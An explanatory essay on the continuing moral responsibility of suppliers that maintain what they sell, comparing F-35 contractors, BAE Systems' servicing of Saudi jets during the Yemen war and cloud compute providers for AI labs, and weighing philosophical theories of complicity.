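# Continuing responsibility of suppliers who maintain and support what they sell: arms makers, cloud providers and chip vendors

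## What does a supplier keep providing after the sale?

Companies that sell weapons, machines or computing power differ in how much they keep providing after the sale. Once a manufacturer has delivered simple bombs to an air force, the air force can store them for years and drop them without further help, and the manufacturer has no way to get them back. Fighter jets need inspections, repairs, spare parts and software updates for decades, and very often the company that built them provides this support.

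The crate of bombs is a *one-off sale*, meaning that the seller provides nothing more afterwards and cannot take the goods back. *Ongoing support* is whatever a supplier provides after the first sale, such as maintenance, spare parts, software updates, staff or rented capacity. Suppliers of *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, vary in the same way. Some sell the chips, while others keep them and rent out their use.

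The difference matters most when the customer does something wrong. *Complicity* is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, and the *principal* is the person or body that commits it. If an air force unlawfully bombs a village, the air force is the principal. The bomb maker and the company that services the jets have both contributed, and either may be complicit. Many people would judge the service company more harshly because it keeps working on the jets while the bombing goes on. Whether they would be right depends partly on what the servicing contributes to the bombing.

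### How a fighter stays in service

The F-35, an American fighter, is a good case because US law requires a yearly audit of its upkeep. The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly it, and so do partner countries and other foreign buyers.

Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, describes two levels of jet maintenance. Organizational-level work happens wherever the squadron is and covers lighter jobs, such as inspecting a jet or replacing a worn part. Depots, which are large repair workshops, do the more intensive repairs. British engineers call the levels "lines" but divide the work in much the same way. For *UK Personnel Supporting the Saudi Armed Forces*, Lewis and Templar (2018) interviewed a former senior manager at BAE Systems, the British arms company. The manager said that Saudi airmen did the basic maintenance at the forward base from which most sorties over Yemen left, while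 jets needing second- or third-line work went back to their main base, where foreign staff worked on them.

Contractors work at both the depot and the squadron. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the latest audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), names Lockheed Martin as the main contractor for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney as the main contractor for the engine. Lockheed plans and leads the depot work, and a Pentagon programme office oversees it. At the squadron, military maintainers cannot repair serious corrosion without contractor support because they lack the technical data (detailed engineering and repair information). The programme office has often found that data too expensive, or the negotiations for it too slow.

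GAO explained in 2019 that air forces flying the F-35 all draw spare parts from one global pool, managed by the prime contractor, instead of owning their own stocks. Under the programme's rules, a part belongs to the US government until somebody fits it to an aircraft. A missing part can ground a jet. A Lockheed study in 2025 found 48 parts whose makers could not keep up with demand, and GAO counts the canopy among the top causes of grounded aircraft. Late software can also keep a new jet from flying missions. Air Force officials told GAO that in fiscal year 2025 the programme accepted new aircraft that were unfit for missions for this reason.

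Britain, like the United States, has sold support along with aircraft. Its 1985 agreement to supply the Saudis with Tornado jets provided for twelve "letters of offer", and Lewis and Templar found that five of them covered training, maintenance and other work in Saudi Arabia.

Upkeep of the F-35 will cost the United States an estimated $1.6 trillion over the life of the programme. Yet the share of time in which an American F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The programme office attributed the low rates largely to slow depot repair and trouble getting parts. Contractors were supporting the fleet throughout, so its readiness would presumably fall further if they stopped, though these figures don't show by how much.

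How Lockheed is paid also bears on complicity. Between 2020 and 2023 it collected over $55 million in bonus fees that depended on the share of time aircraft could perform *all* their missions. GAO criticized these fees because readiness stagnated or got worse while Lockheed was collecting them. Lockheed's contract for 2025 to 2028 ties fees to how often a shortage of spare parts holds aircraft back. Such fees give Lockheed a financial stake in how many jets are ready to fight, whereas a company that just sells bombs has no such stake in what happens after delivery.

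### Four ways to supply compute

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, can get compute in four main ways. The simplest is to buy chips outright. The lab installs them in its own building, and the seller provides nothing more. Such sales are probably rare for new chips, though buying second-hand chips from a failed data centre would come close.

More often the seller keeps supplying software. This includes firmware, the low-level software that makes a chip work and that its maker can update, and drivers, which let other programs use the chip. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes drivers as required for its data-centre products. Under NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*, an ordinary production version of the driver gets bug and security fixes every quarter for up to a year. A long-term version gets them for three years, on a "reasonable effort" basis. After that,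 the chip keeps working with whatever driver its owner last installed, but security holes stay open and newer programs may not run.

Suppliers can also send engineers to help a customer install thousands of chips, trace faults and rewrite programs to run faster. These engineers are the computing industry's closest equivalent to the contractor at the air base, and like that contractor they may see what the customer is trying to do. How much the customer loses when the engineers leave depends on how much its own staff have learned.

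A *cloud provider* rents out computing capacity and continues to operate it, so the customer never has the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that data centres for advanced AI hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that building one costs so much that developers often rent. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, gets capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Kahn notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that the cloud providers own both the buildings and the chips.

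Some arrangements do not fit any one of the four. Anthropic, for example, has also begun to lease chips directly, in data centres that other companies run for it, which falls somewhere between renting and buying. The company owns very little of what it runs on. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and has signed $321.4 billion of leases that have not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter's reading of its stock-market prospectus.

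The table shows where each kind of customer would stand on the day after its supplier left.

| What the supplier provided | What the customer still has the next day | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs, in a one-off sale | All the bombs | Nothing |
| Jets with contractor support | The jets, its own crews, and the skills and data they hold | Depot repair, new parts, software updates |
| Chips, in a one-off sale | Working chips | Nothing |
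| Chips with firmware and driver updates | Working chips with the last software installed | Future bug and security fixes |
| Engineers who help the customer | Working chips and whatever its staff have learned | Expert help with faults and speed |
| Rented cloud capacity | Its models, code and data, if it kept copies elsewhere | All the processing power it rented |

After a year without support, fighter jets would be much worse off than chips, though a day would show little of that difference. A cloud customer, by contrast, would lose all its rented capacity at once and go without until it found another provider with enough to spare. In that respect a cloud provider has a stronger hold over its customer than an aircraft maker does, and anyone who argues from fighter jets to AI has to account for that difference.

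### Contribution, knowledge and the power to stop

Three features of ongoing support might make a supplier more responsible than a one-off seller. The most obvious is that the supplier keeps contributing. Each engine it repairs or hour of computing it rents out adds to what the customer can do at a time when the customer may be doing wrong, whereas a bomb maker's contribution ends with the sale.

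A supplier may also learn more about the customer over time. On the day of the sale, both suppliers can only guess what the customer will do, but a year later a company with staff on the base may know. Cloud providers probably learn less than one might expect. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider has billing records and basic technical data about hardware use, which are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a very large model and how much compute the job has taken. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot check what kind of data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular test on the model. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business, but the worry Forlini describes is commercial, because those suppliers also sell AI products. A supplier could know how much compute a rival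 needs without knowing whether the rival is doing anything wrong.

The remaining feature is the *power to stop*, which is a supplier's practical and legal ability to end its support and so reduce what the customer can do. Contracts often delay its use. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic under terms that let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By November there were two such agreements. According to the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the earliest date for giving notice was January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. If SpaceX had learned something alarming about Anthropic that November, it would have had to keep supplying capacity into the spring, unless another clause allowed it to stop sooner.

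These features usually turn up together, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. They can come apart.

Take a small company that makes one valve for the F-35 and delivers a batch every month. It goes on contributing for as long as the jets fly. But its valves disappear into the shared pool, and GAO found that the Pentagon itself had no records of how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were. The valve maker has little hope of knowing which air force is flying with its valve, and no way to withhold the part from one air force alone. (It could stop deliveries to everybody, so the example is not perfectly pure.)

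A supplier can keep learning about how its products are used even when it no longer provides anything and has nothing it can withdraw. Lewis and Templar report that the British defence ministry had recorded 232 alleged violations of the laws of war by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen by October 2016, and 318 by December 2017. A company that had sold the coalition bombs before the war, and nothing since, could have followed this increase while adding nothing to the air campaign and having no way to take anything back.

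An invented case shows the power to stop on its own more clearly. A company sells a machine with a built-in remote lock, then closes its service department, provides nothing further and collects no data from the machine. It could still switch the machine off at any time. By the definition above, this is not a one-off sale, because the seller can in effect take the goods back, even though it no longer maintains or supplies anything.

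It matters to separate these features because suppliers have them in different amounts. A cloud provider contributes a great deal and can cut the customer off completely once the contract allows, but may know little about what the customer is doing. A maintenance company at an air base may know far more but only be able to slow the fleet down. The maintenance company bears more responsibility if knowledge is what increases it, but the cloud provider does if the power to stop the customer matters more.

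### The exact comparison

A fairer test than bombs against jets compares suppliers of the same goods, so that only the relationship differs. Suppose two companies supply the same jets to the same air force, with the same information and motives on the day of the sale. One hands over the jets with trained crews and ten years of spare parts, then leaves. The other stays and maintains the jets under a yearly contract. The air force later uses the jets to commit a serious wrong. Is the company that stayed more responsible for that wrong than the company that left, and if so, which of the three features makes it more responsible?

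Comparing suppliers that support what they sell with those that don't leaves open how much blame either bears. A supplier that provides support might be more responsible than one that doesn't, yet still bear only a little responsibility. A one-off seller can be gravely complicit, for instance if it sells poison gas to a government knowing that the gas will be used on civilians.

For AI, the question is whether, if a lab committed a serious wrong, a company that rented it computing power month after month would be more responsible than one that sold it the chips and had no further involvement. This does not assume that AI labs are doing anything wrong. Complicity requires a principal who commits a wrong, so if a lab commits none, its suppliers are not complicit, however much compute they provide.

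## What did British maintenance do for the Saudi air force in the Yemen war?

BAE Systems supplied the Tornado and Typhoon jets that made up just under half of Saudi Arabia's combat aircraft, and its staff were still maintaining them when the Saudis went to war. In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition intervened in Yemen's civil war to restore a government that the Houthis, an insurgent group, had overthrown. The coalition bombed Yemen until a truce in April 2022. Its air raids had killed nearly 9,000 civilians by early 2021, according to Daily Maverick's *Days after Khashoggi killing, British military sold crucial spare parts* (2021). *Britain's Role in Yemen's Brutal War Must End* (Wearing, 2026), an opinion piece against British arms sales, cites an estimate that the whole war killed 377,000 people, including those who died from the hunger and disease it caused.

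Much of the public evidence about British support comes from Lewis and Templar. They interviewed former defence ministry staff and a small number of people who had worked for BAE and other contractors in Saudi Arabia between 2000 and 2016, from senior managers down to armourers, who fit weapons to aircraft. All spoke anonymously. Lewis and Templar compared these accounts with papers from the National Archives, replies to freedom-of-information requests, BAE's job specifications and CVs employees had posted online. They sent BAE their findings and got no response.

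This evidence is uneven. The archive papers are good evidence of what the two governments agreed. A job specification shows what BAE wanted somebody to do, which may differ from what that person did. CVs may exaggerate, because people write them to impress employers. Few recent employees would talk. BAE asks many departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and has paid up to £15,000 for a signature.

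### The agreements and the promise to stay in wartime

British companies began selling to the Saudi armed forces in the mid-1960s. From 1973 the two governments made the agreements themselves, starting with one that covered maintenance and training for Lightning fighters. Under the Al Yamamah agreements of 1985 and 1986, Britain supplied 72 Tornados, and it agreed in 1993 to supply 48 more. The Al Salam agreement of 2005 added 72 Typhoons with a full support package. The British defence ministry hires BAE to do the work and recovers the cost from the Saudi government, though BAE also answers to the Saudis day to day.

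Both governments expected Saudis to replace the foreign staff, and the 1973 agreement called for a plan within three months. Seven years later, British officials privately doubted that the Saudi air force would ever operate effectively without substantial foreign help. BAE's predecessor had about 2,000 employees in Saudi Arabia at the time, and by 2018 BAE had more than three times as many.

"Saudisation", as people in the programme called it, only got properly under way in the 1990s, and Lewis and Templar found it still incomplete in 2018. A retired Tornado armourer gave them one reason. BAE had hired him as a trainer, but at first there were hardly any trainees, so he and his colleagues did the work themselves. When trainees came, they left at seven in the evening, while the foreigners' night shift ran until eleven. It was easier to let experienced people do the job. Each new type of aircraft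 presumably also gave the Saudis more to learn.

The governments also settled what British staff would do in a war. A draft from October 1985, copying the 1973 agreement, committed British civilian and military personnel to remain in Saudi Arabia for the "arming and support" of aircraft during an armed conflict, but forbade them to take part in the conflict itself. The Foreign Office's Middle East department objected that this would require British staff to prepare Saudi jets for action, rather than merely allow them to. It wrote that the clause might at best compromise British neutrality in other countries' wars, and at worst could expose Britain to accusations of an undercover role in "unlawful military adventures".

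The defence ministry's next draft dropped the commitment, but the final text of 1986 restored it. Lewis and Templar know this from a 1990 briefing in Downing Street papers that the National Archives released, perhaps by accident. The clause does not make British help depend on whether the war is lawful. A defence ministry official told a tribunal in 2008 that the 1985 and 1986 agreements were still in force, so the promise probably covered the Tornados that bombed Yemen. The Al Salam agreement is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a similar promise for the Typhoons.

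Despite the promise, if war broke out, the British government could consult the Saudis and then suspend the whole arrangement. Lewis and Templar describe this as an all-or-nothing right, which Britain chose not to use over Yemen. The right belonged to the government. BAE was the ministry's contractor and could presumably only break its contract or decline the next one.

### What the staff did after 2015

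About 7,000 people were supporting the Saudi forces under these and related programmes. BAE had 6,200 employees in the country in 2016, including Saudis and 22 members of the Royal Air Force (RAF) on loan to the company. About 500 more people worked for an Airbus subsidiary on communications for the Saudi National Guard. Around 200 British officials and officers supervised the contracts or advised Saudi headquarters. Few of these people worked close to the fighting units. Technicians put the number of foreigners with an operational squadron at between 5 and 15.

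During the war, BAE's staff continued to do the deeper servicing of jets that flew over Yemen. A BAE job specification from February 2017 was for an armaments controller who would oversee maintenance on all 81 Tornado ground-attack aircraft, including those at forward bases. British nationals worked as weapons supervisors and armourers at Taif, a base from which Typhoons flew into Yemen. Others managed munitions stocks, ran the supply chain or trained aircrew.

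BAE did pull some staff back, but the detailed evidence for this comes from an earlier campaign. When Saudi jets began bombing northern Yemen in November 2009, the Tornado armourer helped to arm them until his managers told the foreigners to stop. Saudis then loaded the weapons while he and his colleagues watched from behind, ready to whisper a warning if they saw something unsafe. But he said the foreigners still worked late at night, doing all the maintenance that got the jets ready to fly.

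Lewis and Templar think this mix of advising and hands-on work continued after 2015. But a senior BAE manager who was in Saudi Arabia at the time told them that the number of foreigners working on the jets had fallen significantly over five years.

Britain withdrew more completely from work on cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It had sold the Saudis 500 BL-755 cluster bombs in the late 1980s. At the end of 2008, as an international ban approached, it stopped helping to maintain, handle or store them. It also offered to take them away, destroy them and supply newer guided bombs in exchange. The Saudis refused, and in December 2016 both governments admitted that Saudi jets had dropped BL-755s in the Yemen war. At least some of the bombs had lasted for years without British help, though the jets that dropped them presumably could not have.

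BAE's presence on the bases gave it some knowledge of the war. A former ministry official said that BAE received reports of how much ammunition the jets had used, so it would very probably have known when they used British munitions over Yemen, though not necessarily what they hit. The ministry denies that BAE had to pass this information on to it. BAE employees had detailed procedures for reporting safety faults and, after 2009, bribery, but those Lewis and Templar interviewed knew of none for reporting possible war crimes. The government told the High Court in 2016 that it drew on British personnel in Saudi Arabia when it judged the risk of violations, but the ministry had given them no guidance on reporting violations.

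BAE could also refuse particular tasks without leaving altogether, at least when its own staff were at risk. In the mid-2000s the Saudis proposed using French cannon ammunition from the 1970s in their Hawk jets. BAE could not confirm that the ammunition was safe and would not let its employees work with it.

Most of the support services needed no export licence, so officials usually did not have to consider the risk of war crimes before British technicians repaired Saudi jets. They did have to consider it before licensing the export of British bombs for those jets.

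BAE's contracts came up for renewal during the war. A *renewal point* is when a supplier decides again whether to continue. The table follows *BAE & Saudi Arabia* by the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group that collected the contracts from BAE's annual reports, except for the 2009 estimate, which comes from City AM's *BAE secures Saudi Typhoon support deal*.

| Year agreed | What BAE would support | Length | Value |
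|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Typhoons | Three years | Up to £450 million (estimate) |
| 2012 | Tornados and other equipment | To the end of 2016 | £3.4 billion |
| 2013 | Typhoons | Five years | £1.8 billion |
| 2017 | Tornados and other equipment | To the end of 2021 | Not listed |
| 2018 | Typhoons | To 2022 | £3.2 billion |

The last two agreements came after the bombing had begun. The defence ministry's count of alleged violations was still rising when it and BAE agreed the 2018 contract, so both had reason to reconsider. The sums also show how much BAE stood to lose.

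### Would the jets have stopped within a fortnight?

In a Quicksilver Media film that Channel 4 broadcast on 1 April 2019, a former BAE employee said that without BAE's staff, "in 7 to 14 days there wouldn't be a jet in the sky". Yahya Assiri, a former Saudi air force officer, said in the same film that the Saudis could not keep the Typhoon flying without the British. CAAT's *UK arms to Saudi Arabia* quotes them both.

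The employee had recently worked in Saudi Arabia and had seen the maintenance first-hand. But the employee is anonymous, and the quotation includes no figures for breakdowns or stocks of parts. It also applies only to the number of aircraft the Saudis had and the pace at which they were flying them. A commander who lost the British staff could fly less and save the jets in the best condition for the most important missions.

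Simple arithmetic shows how strong the claim is. Suppose that each day a fixed share of the jets still flying develops a fault that Saudi crews cannot fix. That share would have to be about 19 percent for 95 percent of the fleet to be out of action after 14 days. At 5 percent, about half the fleet would still be flying after 14 days and a fifth after a month. These rates are hypothetical, and the true rate for the Saudi fleet doesn't seem to be public.

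Losing key staff can also ground a fleet. Lewis and Templar found the CV of a British supervisor who ran the daily work of a flight line of 24 Typhoons and made sure the jets stayed airworthy. If several people in such posts left together, many jets with no faults might stay on the ground until someone else took over. That could happen quickly, which is the best reason to take the fortnight figure seriously.

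A shortage of deep maintenance would take longer to affect the fleet. A Typhoon is due for one of its heaviest overhauls after 2,500 flying hours, and a jet that flew 250 hours a year would take ten years to reach that point. Jets in a large fleet reach it at different times, so missing these overhauls would take them out of service gradually.

Spare parts probably fall somewhere in between. Daily Maverick found that the British defence ministry made 16 deals between 2018 and 2020 to sell surplus parts from the RAF's Tornados, through BAE, for the Saudi fleet. Geoff Currums, a retired RAF squadron leader who had taught some Saudi pilots, looked at the records and called the parts "absolutely critical" for continuing operations in Yemen. All the production lines for Tornado parts except BAE's had closed. This is good evidence that the Saudis needed British parts, but it doesn't show how many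 they had in stock.

Britain never stopped maintaining Saudi jets for long enough to show how much the air force depended on that work. In mid-2019 the Court of Appeal ordered ministers to grant no new licences for arms to Saudi Arabia until they had reviewed the risk of war crimes. The order did not cover open licences already in force, and the ministry made four more Tornado deals under one of them before normal licensing resumed in July 2020. The jets kept flying during the pause, but their maintenance had largely continued.

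If the British-supplied jets had stopped flying, the Saudis would still have had their American F-15s, which CAAT says the Americans support in a similar way to BAE. Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wrote in 2018 that the whole Saudi air force would be grounded if *either* the United States or Britain cut off logistical support. That seems too strong, because if the Americans had kept the F-15s flying, a British withdrawal would have grounded about half the force, and the Saudis could have shifted some missions to the other half.

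Saudi jets went on bombing after two American decisions to limit support, but neither decision shows what would have happened without maintenance. In November 2018 the United States stopped refuelling coalition aircraft in the air, which only lets jets fly further or stay up longer. In February 2021 President Biden announced an end to American support for offensive operations in Yemen, but this did not withdraw the contractors who serviced the F-15s.

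If Britain had withdrawn its maintenance, the Tornados and Typhoons would most likely have flown much less within weeks or months. That would have been a large loss to the air campaign. The claim that all of them would have stopped flying within a fortnight rests on one anonymous witness.

### What the government and BAE say in reply

The British government was open about helping. In March 2015 the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, offered spare parts, maintenance, technical advice and resupply, and promised to support the Saudis "in every practical way short of engaging in combat". Ministers and BAE have since answered critics with three main arguments.

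British staff appear to have taken no part in the attacks. The defence ministry told Parliament, in an answer on the website Parallel Parliament, that they did not prepare aircraft for operations, load weapons or plan sorties. Lewis and Templar found no evidence that British employees chose targets, flew the aircraft or released weapons. BAE had jobs for weapons-loading technicians, but they could have taught Saudis or loaded weapons for training, so the job title doesn't disprove the ministry's statement.

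The denial, if true, rebuts the charge that British staff took part in the strikes, but it does not cover maintenance. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the ministry confirmed that RAF staff on loan to BAE had done routine engineering on aircraft engaged in Yemen. It also told Parliament, in an answer on the same site, that British-contracted staff supported the safe storage and issue of weapons. The ministry still says its staff gave no "direct support" to squadrons when they were engaged in the war. These statements can all be true if "direct support" means preparing a jet for a particular mission, but a technician who repaired the same jet a week earlier would still have helped it fly.

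BAE and the ministry also describe the support as routine and long agreed. A technician may well do the same repair in peace and in war, and BAE did not create this service for Yemen. BAE's chairman, Roger Carr, said that the company maintained equipment but was "not involved in any military action", according to a press report reproduced in the blog post *the war profiteer* (2017). He said its staff made sure that the aircraft could "perform to the specification". For a ground-attack jet, that includes dropping bombs. Carr seemed to accept this when he said "We provide the stick", after quoting Theodore Roosevelt's advice to speak softly and carry a big stick.

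The age of the agreements explains why BAE's staff were on the bases when the war began. It explains less well why they were still there three years later, after two new support contracts, when the government had a right to suspend the arrangement. Calling the repairs in those years "routine" does not settle the separate question of whether each one was a fresh contribution to wrongdoing.

BAE told Daily Maverick that its work was subject to the British government's approval and oversight. But ministers had told a parliamentary committee in 2016 that they lacked "full visibility" of how many people the main contractor had in Saudi Arabia. Lewis and Templar find the ministers' claim hard to believe, because the ministry hired BAE, audited its costs and had its own team there. If both statements are accurate, the company was leaving the judgement about the war to a government that did not know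 in detail what the company was doing.

Since the war resumed in 2026, the British government's main argument for this support has been that Britain is helping Saudi Arabia to defend itself.

### Support in 2026

In *UK To Ramp Up Support for Saudi War in Yemen*, an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, DeCamp (2026) blames the Saudis for restarting the war by bombing the airport in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, on 13 July. The British government emphasises Houthi missile and drone attacks against Saudi Arabia. Harding (2026) reports in *Britain to send RAF refuelling tanker to bolster Saudi air defences* that the government agreed in September to send an RAF tanker, which would keep Saudi Typhoons in the air for longer.

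On 20 October the government extended the refuelling by 90 days. It also promised RAF Typhoons to patrol over Saudi Arabia, a transport aircraft, and military advisers for Saudi staff officers. The RAF's own jets would not strike the Houthis. But the "defensive" Saudi operations that Britain refuels can include bombing Yemen, because the government's statement, *Military Assistance to the defence of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Coaker, 2026), counts operations meant to "degrade Houthi military targets in Yemen" as defensive.

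The argument has some merit, because a country under missile attack may strike back at the launchers, and a supplier that helps it do so is not helping an aggressor. But a country can fight a defensive war unlawfully, such as by bombing without regard for civilians, and most of the alleged violations since 2015 concern how the Saudis bombed. CAAT's *Solidarity with Yemen* reports that Saudi air strikes caused more civilian casualties in September 2026 than in any month since 2022. The government replies that it expects the Saudis to obey international law and will monitor whether they do.

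BAE's maintenance work continues. The company reported progress under the Saudi-British programme in February 2026 and hopes to sell the Saudis more Typhoons. CAAT puts BAE's Saudi workforce at 6,800, slightly more than Lewis and Templar's earlier count.

The Saudis may nonetheless depend less on foreign workers than they did. In June BAE's Saudi company announced the first 2,500-hour servicing of a Typhoon outside the countries that build it. The work took 180 days at Taif, and 80 percent of the workforce was Saudi, according to Defence Blog's *Saudi base completes first Typhoon heavy overhaul outside Europe*. This is progress, more than fifty years after the first plan to replace the foreigners, but it does not make the air force independent of BAE, which employs many of the Saudis who maintain the jets. If BAE withdrew, these workers could stay and keep working, but they would probably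 still need parts and technical data from Europe.

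## Is each repair or delivery a new contribution to wrongdoing?

A technician who replaces a worn pump lets a jet fly on days when it would otherwise have been grounded. In this causal sense, every repair contributes something new, even if the work is routine. But the company knew when it sold the jet that pumps wear out. If it already deserves some blame for the sale, it is not obvious that it deserves more each time it sends a pump.

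The answer depends on what makes a helper complicit. Some philosophers judge this by how much the helper contributed and what it knew, and others by whether it took part in the wrongdoer's project.

### Grading a supplier's contribution

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) sets a low threshold for complicity. A supplier crosses it by voluntarily doing something that contributes to another party's wrong, if it knows, or could and should have known, that it is contributing and that the other party is doing wrong. Crossing the threshold does not require wanting the wrong to happen, and it means only that the supplier has a case to answer. One of the book's cases is the aid agencies in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the genocide. Such an agency may be complicit and still be right to stay, if leaving would be worse.

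How much blame a supplier bears then depends on how bad the wrong is (B), how responsible the supplier is for its own act (R), how much the act contributes (C) and how far the supplier shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R depends on whether the supplier acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing and knew that the other party's act was wrong. If any of these is entirely absent, R is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint helps the robbers but bears no blame. Because "could and should have known" counts as knowledge, a supplier can't reduce R to zero by not asking.

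The term R × S applies to helpers who want the wrong done. Leaving B out of it is a little odd, since sharing the purpose of a massacre is surely worse than sharing the purpose of a theft. For most suppliers S is close to zero, so R × B × C accounts for nearly all of the total.

In the earlier example, two companies supply the same air force with identical jets. One leaves behind trained crews and ten years of parts, while the other stays to maintain the jets. Some years later the air force bombs a town unlawfully.

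| Factor | What it measures | The company that left | The company that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the customer's wrong is | The same | The same |
| Voluntariness | Whether the supplier acts freely | Yes | Yes at the sale and at each renewal, less so in between |
| Knowledge of contribution | Whether it knows that it is helping | It could foresee this | It can watch it happen |
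| Knowledge of the wrong | Whether it knows that the customer does wrong | A forecast | Perhaps reports of earlier raids |
| Centrality | How far the wrong depends on its help | High | High |
| Proximity | How directly the help leads to the wrong | Years and many decisions away | Sometimes days away |
| Irreversibility | Whether the help locks in what follows | Yes | Only until the repair wears out |
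| Timing | When it helps | Before the wrongs | Before and between them |
| Planning role | Whether it helps to plan the wrong | No | No, unless its staff plan missions |
| Responsiveness | Whether it adjusts to the customer's plans | No | Yes, it repairs more when the jets fly more |
| Shared purpose | Whether it wants the wrong done | Normally no | Normally no |

The company that stayed comes out worse on knowledge, proximity, timing and responsiveness. Lepora and Goodin care about proximity because each chance event or free choice between the help and the wrong makes it less certain that one will lead to the other. Far fewer of these come between an engine repair on Monday and a raid on Thursday than between a sale and a raid ten years later.

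The company that left cannot get the spare parts back or untrain the crews, so its one act locked in ten years of flying. That irreversibility counts against it. The company that stayed may also be slightly less to blame because it could face heavy penalties for stopping mid-contract. Those penalties make its next repair a little less free than the original sale, although it chose to sign the contract.

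The centrality of a supplier's act is the share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which that act is necessary. If an air force would bomb the town with the supported jets in six cases out of ten, and with artillery or other aircraft in the other four, the centrality of the support is 0.6. Lepora and Goodin also count the size of the contribution. The two companies should score about the same, because the one that left also provided ten years of support, all at once, and the crews and parts it left behind can keep jets flying as well as a maintenance contract can. This is easy to miss when the comparison is with a bomb maker.

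It is harder to judge whether a supplier shares its customer's purpose when it is paid to keep weapons ready for use, as Lockheed is on the F-35. As Christensen (2020) points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, an arms exporter usually plans just to make money, and that plan would succeed even if rebels destroyed the weapons straight after delivery. A maintenance company's plan would then fail, because it would have nothing left to maintain. So the company that stayed to maintain the jets does want them to be able to fly. That doesn't mean it wants them to bomb a town, since it could earn the same fees if they only flew patrols.

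In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), their short summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin also grade contributions by frequency. A company that makes hundreds of repairs would do badly on this measure, but frequency can mislead. Ten years of parts count as one contribution if sent in a single shipment, but as 120 if delivered monthly. It would be strange if splitting up the shipment by itself made the supplier worse. It matters more that a supplier that delivers every month can reconsider between deliveries, and may know more each time.

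Lepora and Goodin's formula has no weights for its factors, so it can't give a total. They call it a "decision heuristic" in the book's abstract, and it can't be much more than that.

### Taking part

The rival view starts from whether a helper took part, rather than how much they contributed. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. No single airman made a significant difference to the firestorm, yet Kutz argues that all of them were accountable for it because each was doing his part in the raid. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes and criticises his Complicity Principle, under which participants answer for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

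A helper can be complicit without causing anything. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, imagines a man who gives a group of killers an extra rifle in case theirs jam. If their own rifles work, the extra one plays no part in the death, but the man is still an accomplice. A supplier that fills a warehouse with spare engines the air force never needs would be in a similar position if it was taking part in the campaign.

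If Kutz is right, it makes little sense to count repairs. A mechanic who works one night shift has joined the same project as one who works a hundred, and both answer for the same raids. One may deserve more blame, for instance because they knew more, but the hundredth repair does not create a new wrong.

Mechanics could reply that their project is repairing aircraft and that bombing is someone else's. Pauer-Studer retells two cases that Kutz uses against this kind of reply. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He may have doubts about what the company is doing, but Kutz thinks he takes part in its project because he keeps working with it. In the second, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works on a technology with likely military uses in a university lab that the US Defense Department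 funds. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz thinks her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

A mechanic at a forward base is in a weaker position than Miriam, because he can see the jets take off and return without their bombs. BAE's chairman made an argument similar to Miriam's when he said that his company maintained equipment but took no part in military action.

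Pauer-Studer argues that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Some people are good enough at rationalising to believe for a whole career that they only fix aircraft. She would ask instead whether that description is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation in which the person has a role. If a unit exists to send out armed jets, "I only fix aircraft" fails her test, however sincerely the mechanic believes it.

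It is less clear that a firm takes part in its customer's war. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the same book, Kutz includes contracts, conspiracy and employment among the links that can make people participants. But a company that sells bombs only once also has a contract. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz conflates participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and a country that lends ships to a friendly country at war can contribute to the war without joining it.

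By that distinction, a firm that posts spare parts from abroad contributes from outside, while a firm whose staff live on the base, plan their shifts around the flying programme and must stay to support the arming of jets in wartime, as the British-Saudi agreement of 1986 provided, is much closer to taking part. So on Kutz's view, too, the company that stayed tends to be in a worse position than the company that left, but this is because it works so closely with the customer, and the number of repairs matters little.

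On Kutz's view, participants may have to answer for too much. Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, compare a looter who shyly steals from shops that others have broken into with one who runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting. Kutz holds both blameworthy for the same things. Collins and de Haan would widen what a person answers for only to the extent that the participants share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. A mechanic on the flight line may know a lot about what the others are doing but have little influence on them, while a worker in an overseas depot may have little knowledge or influence.

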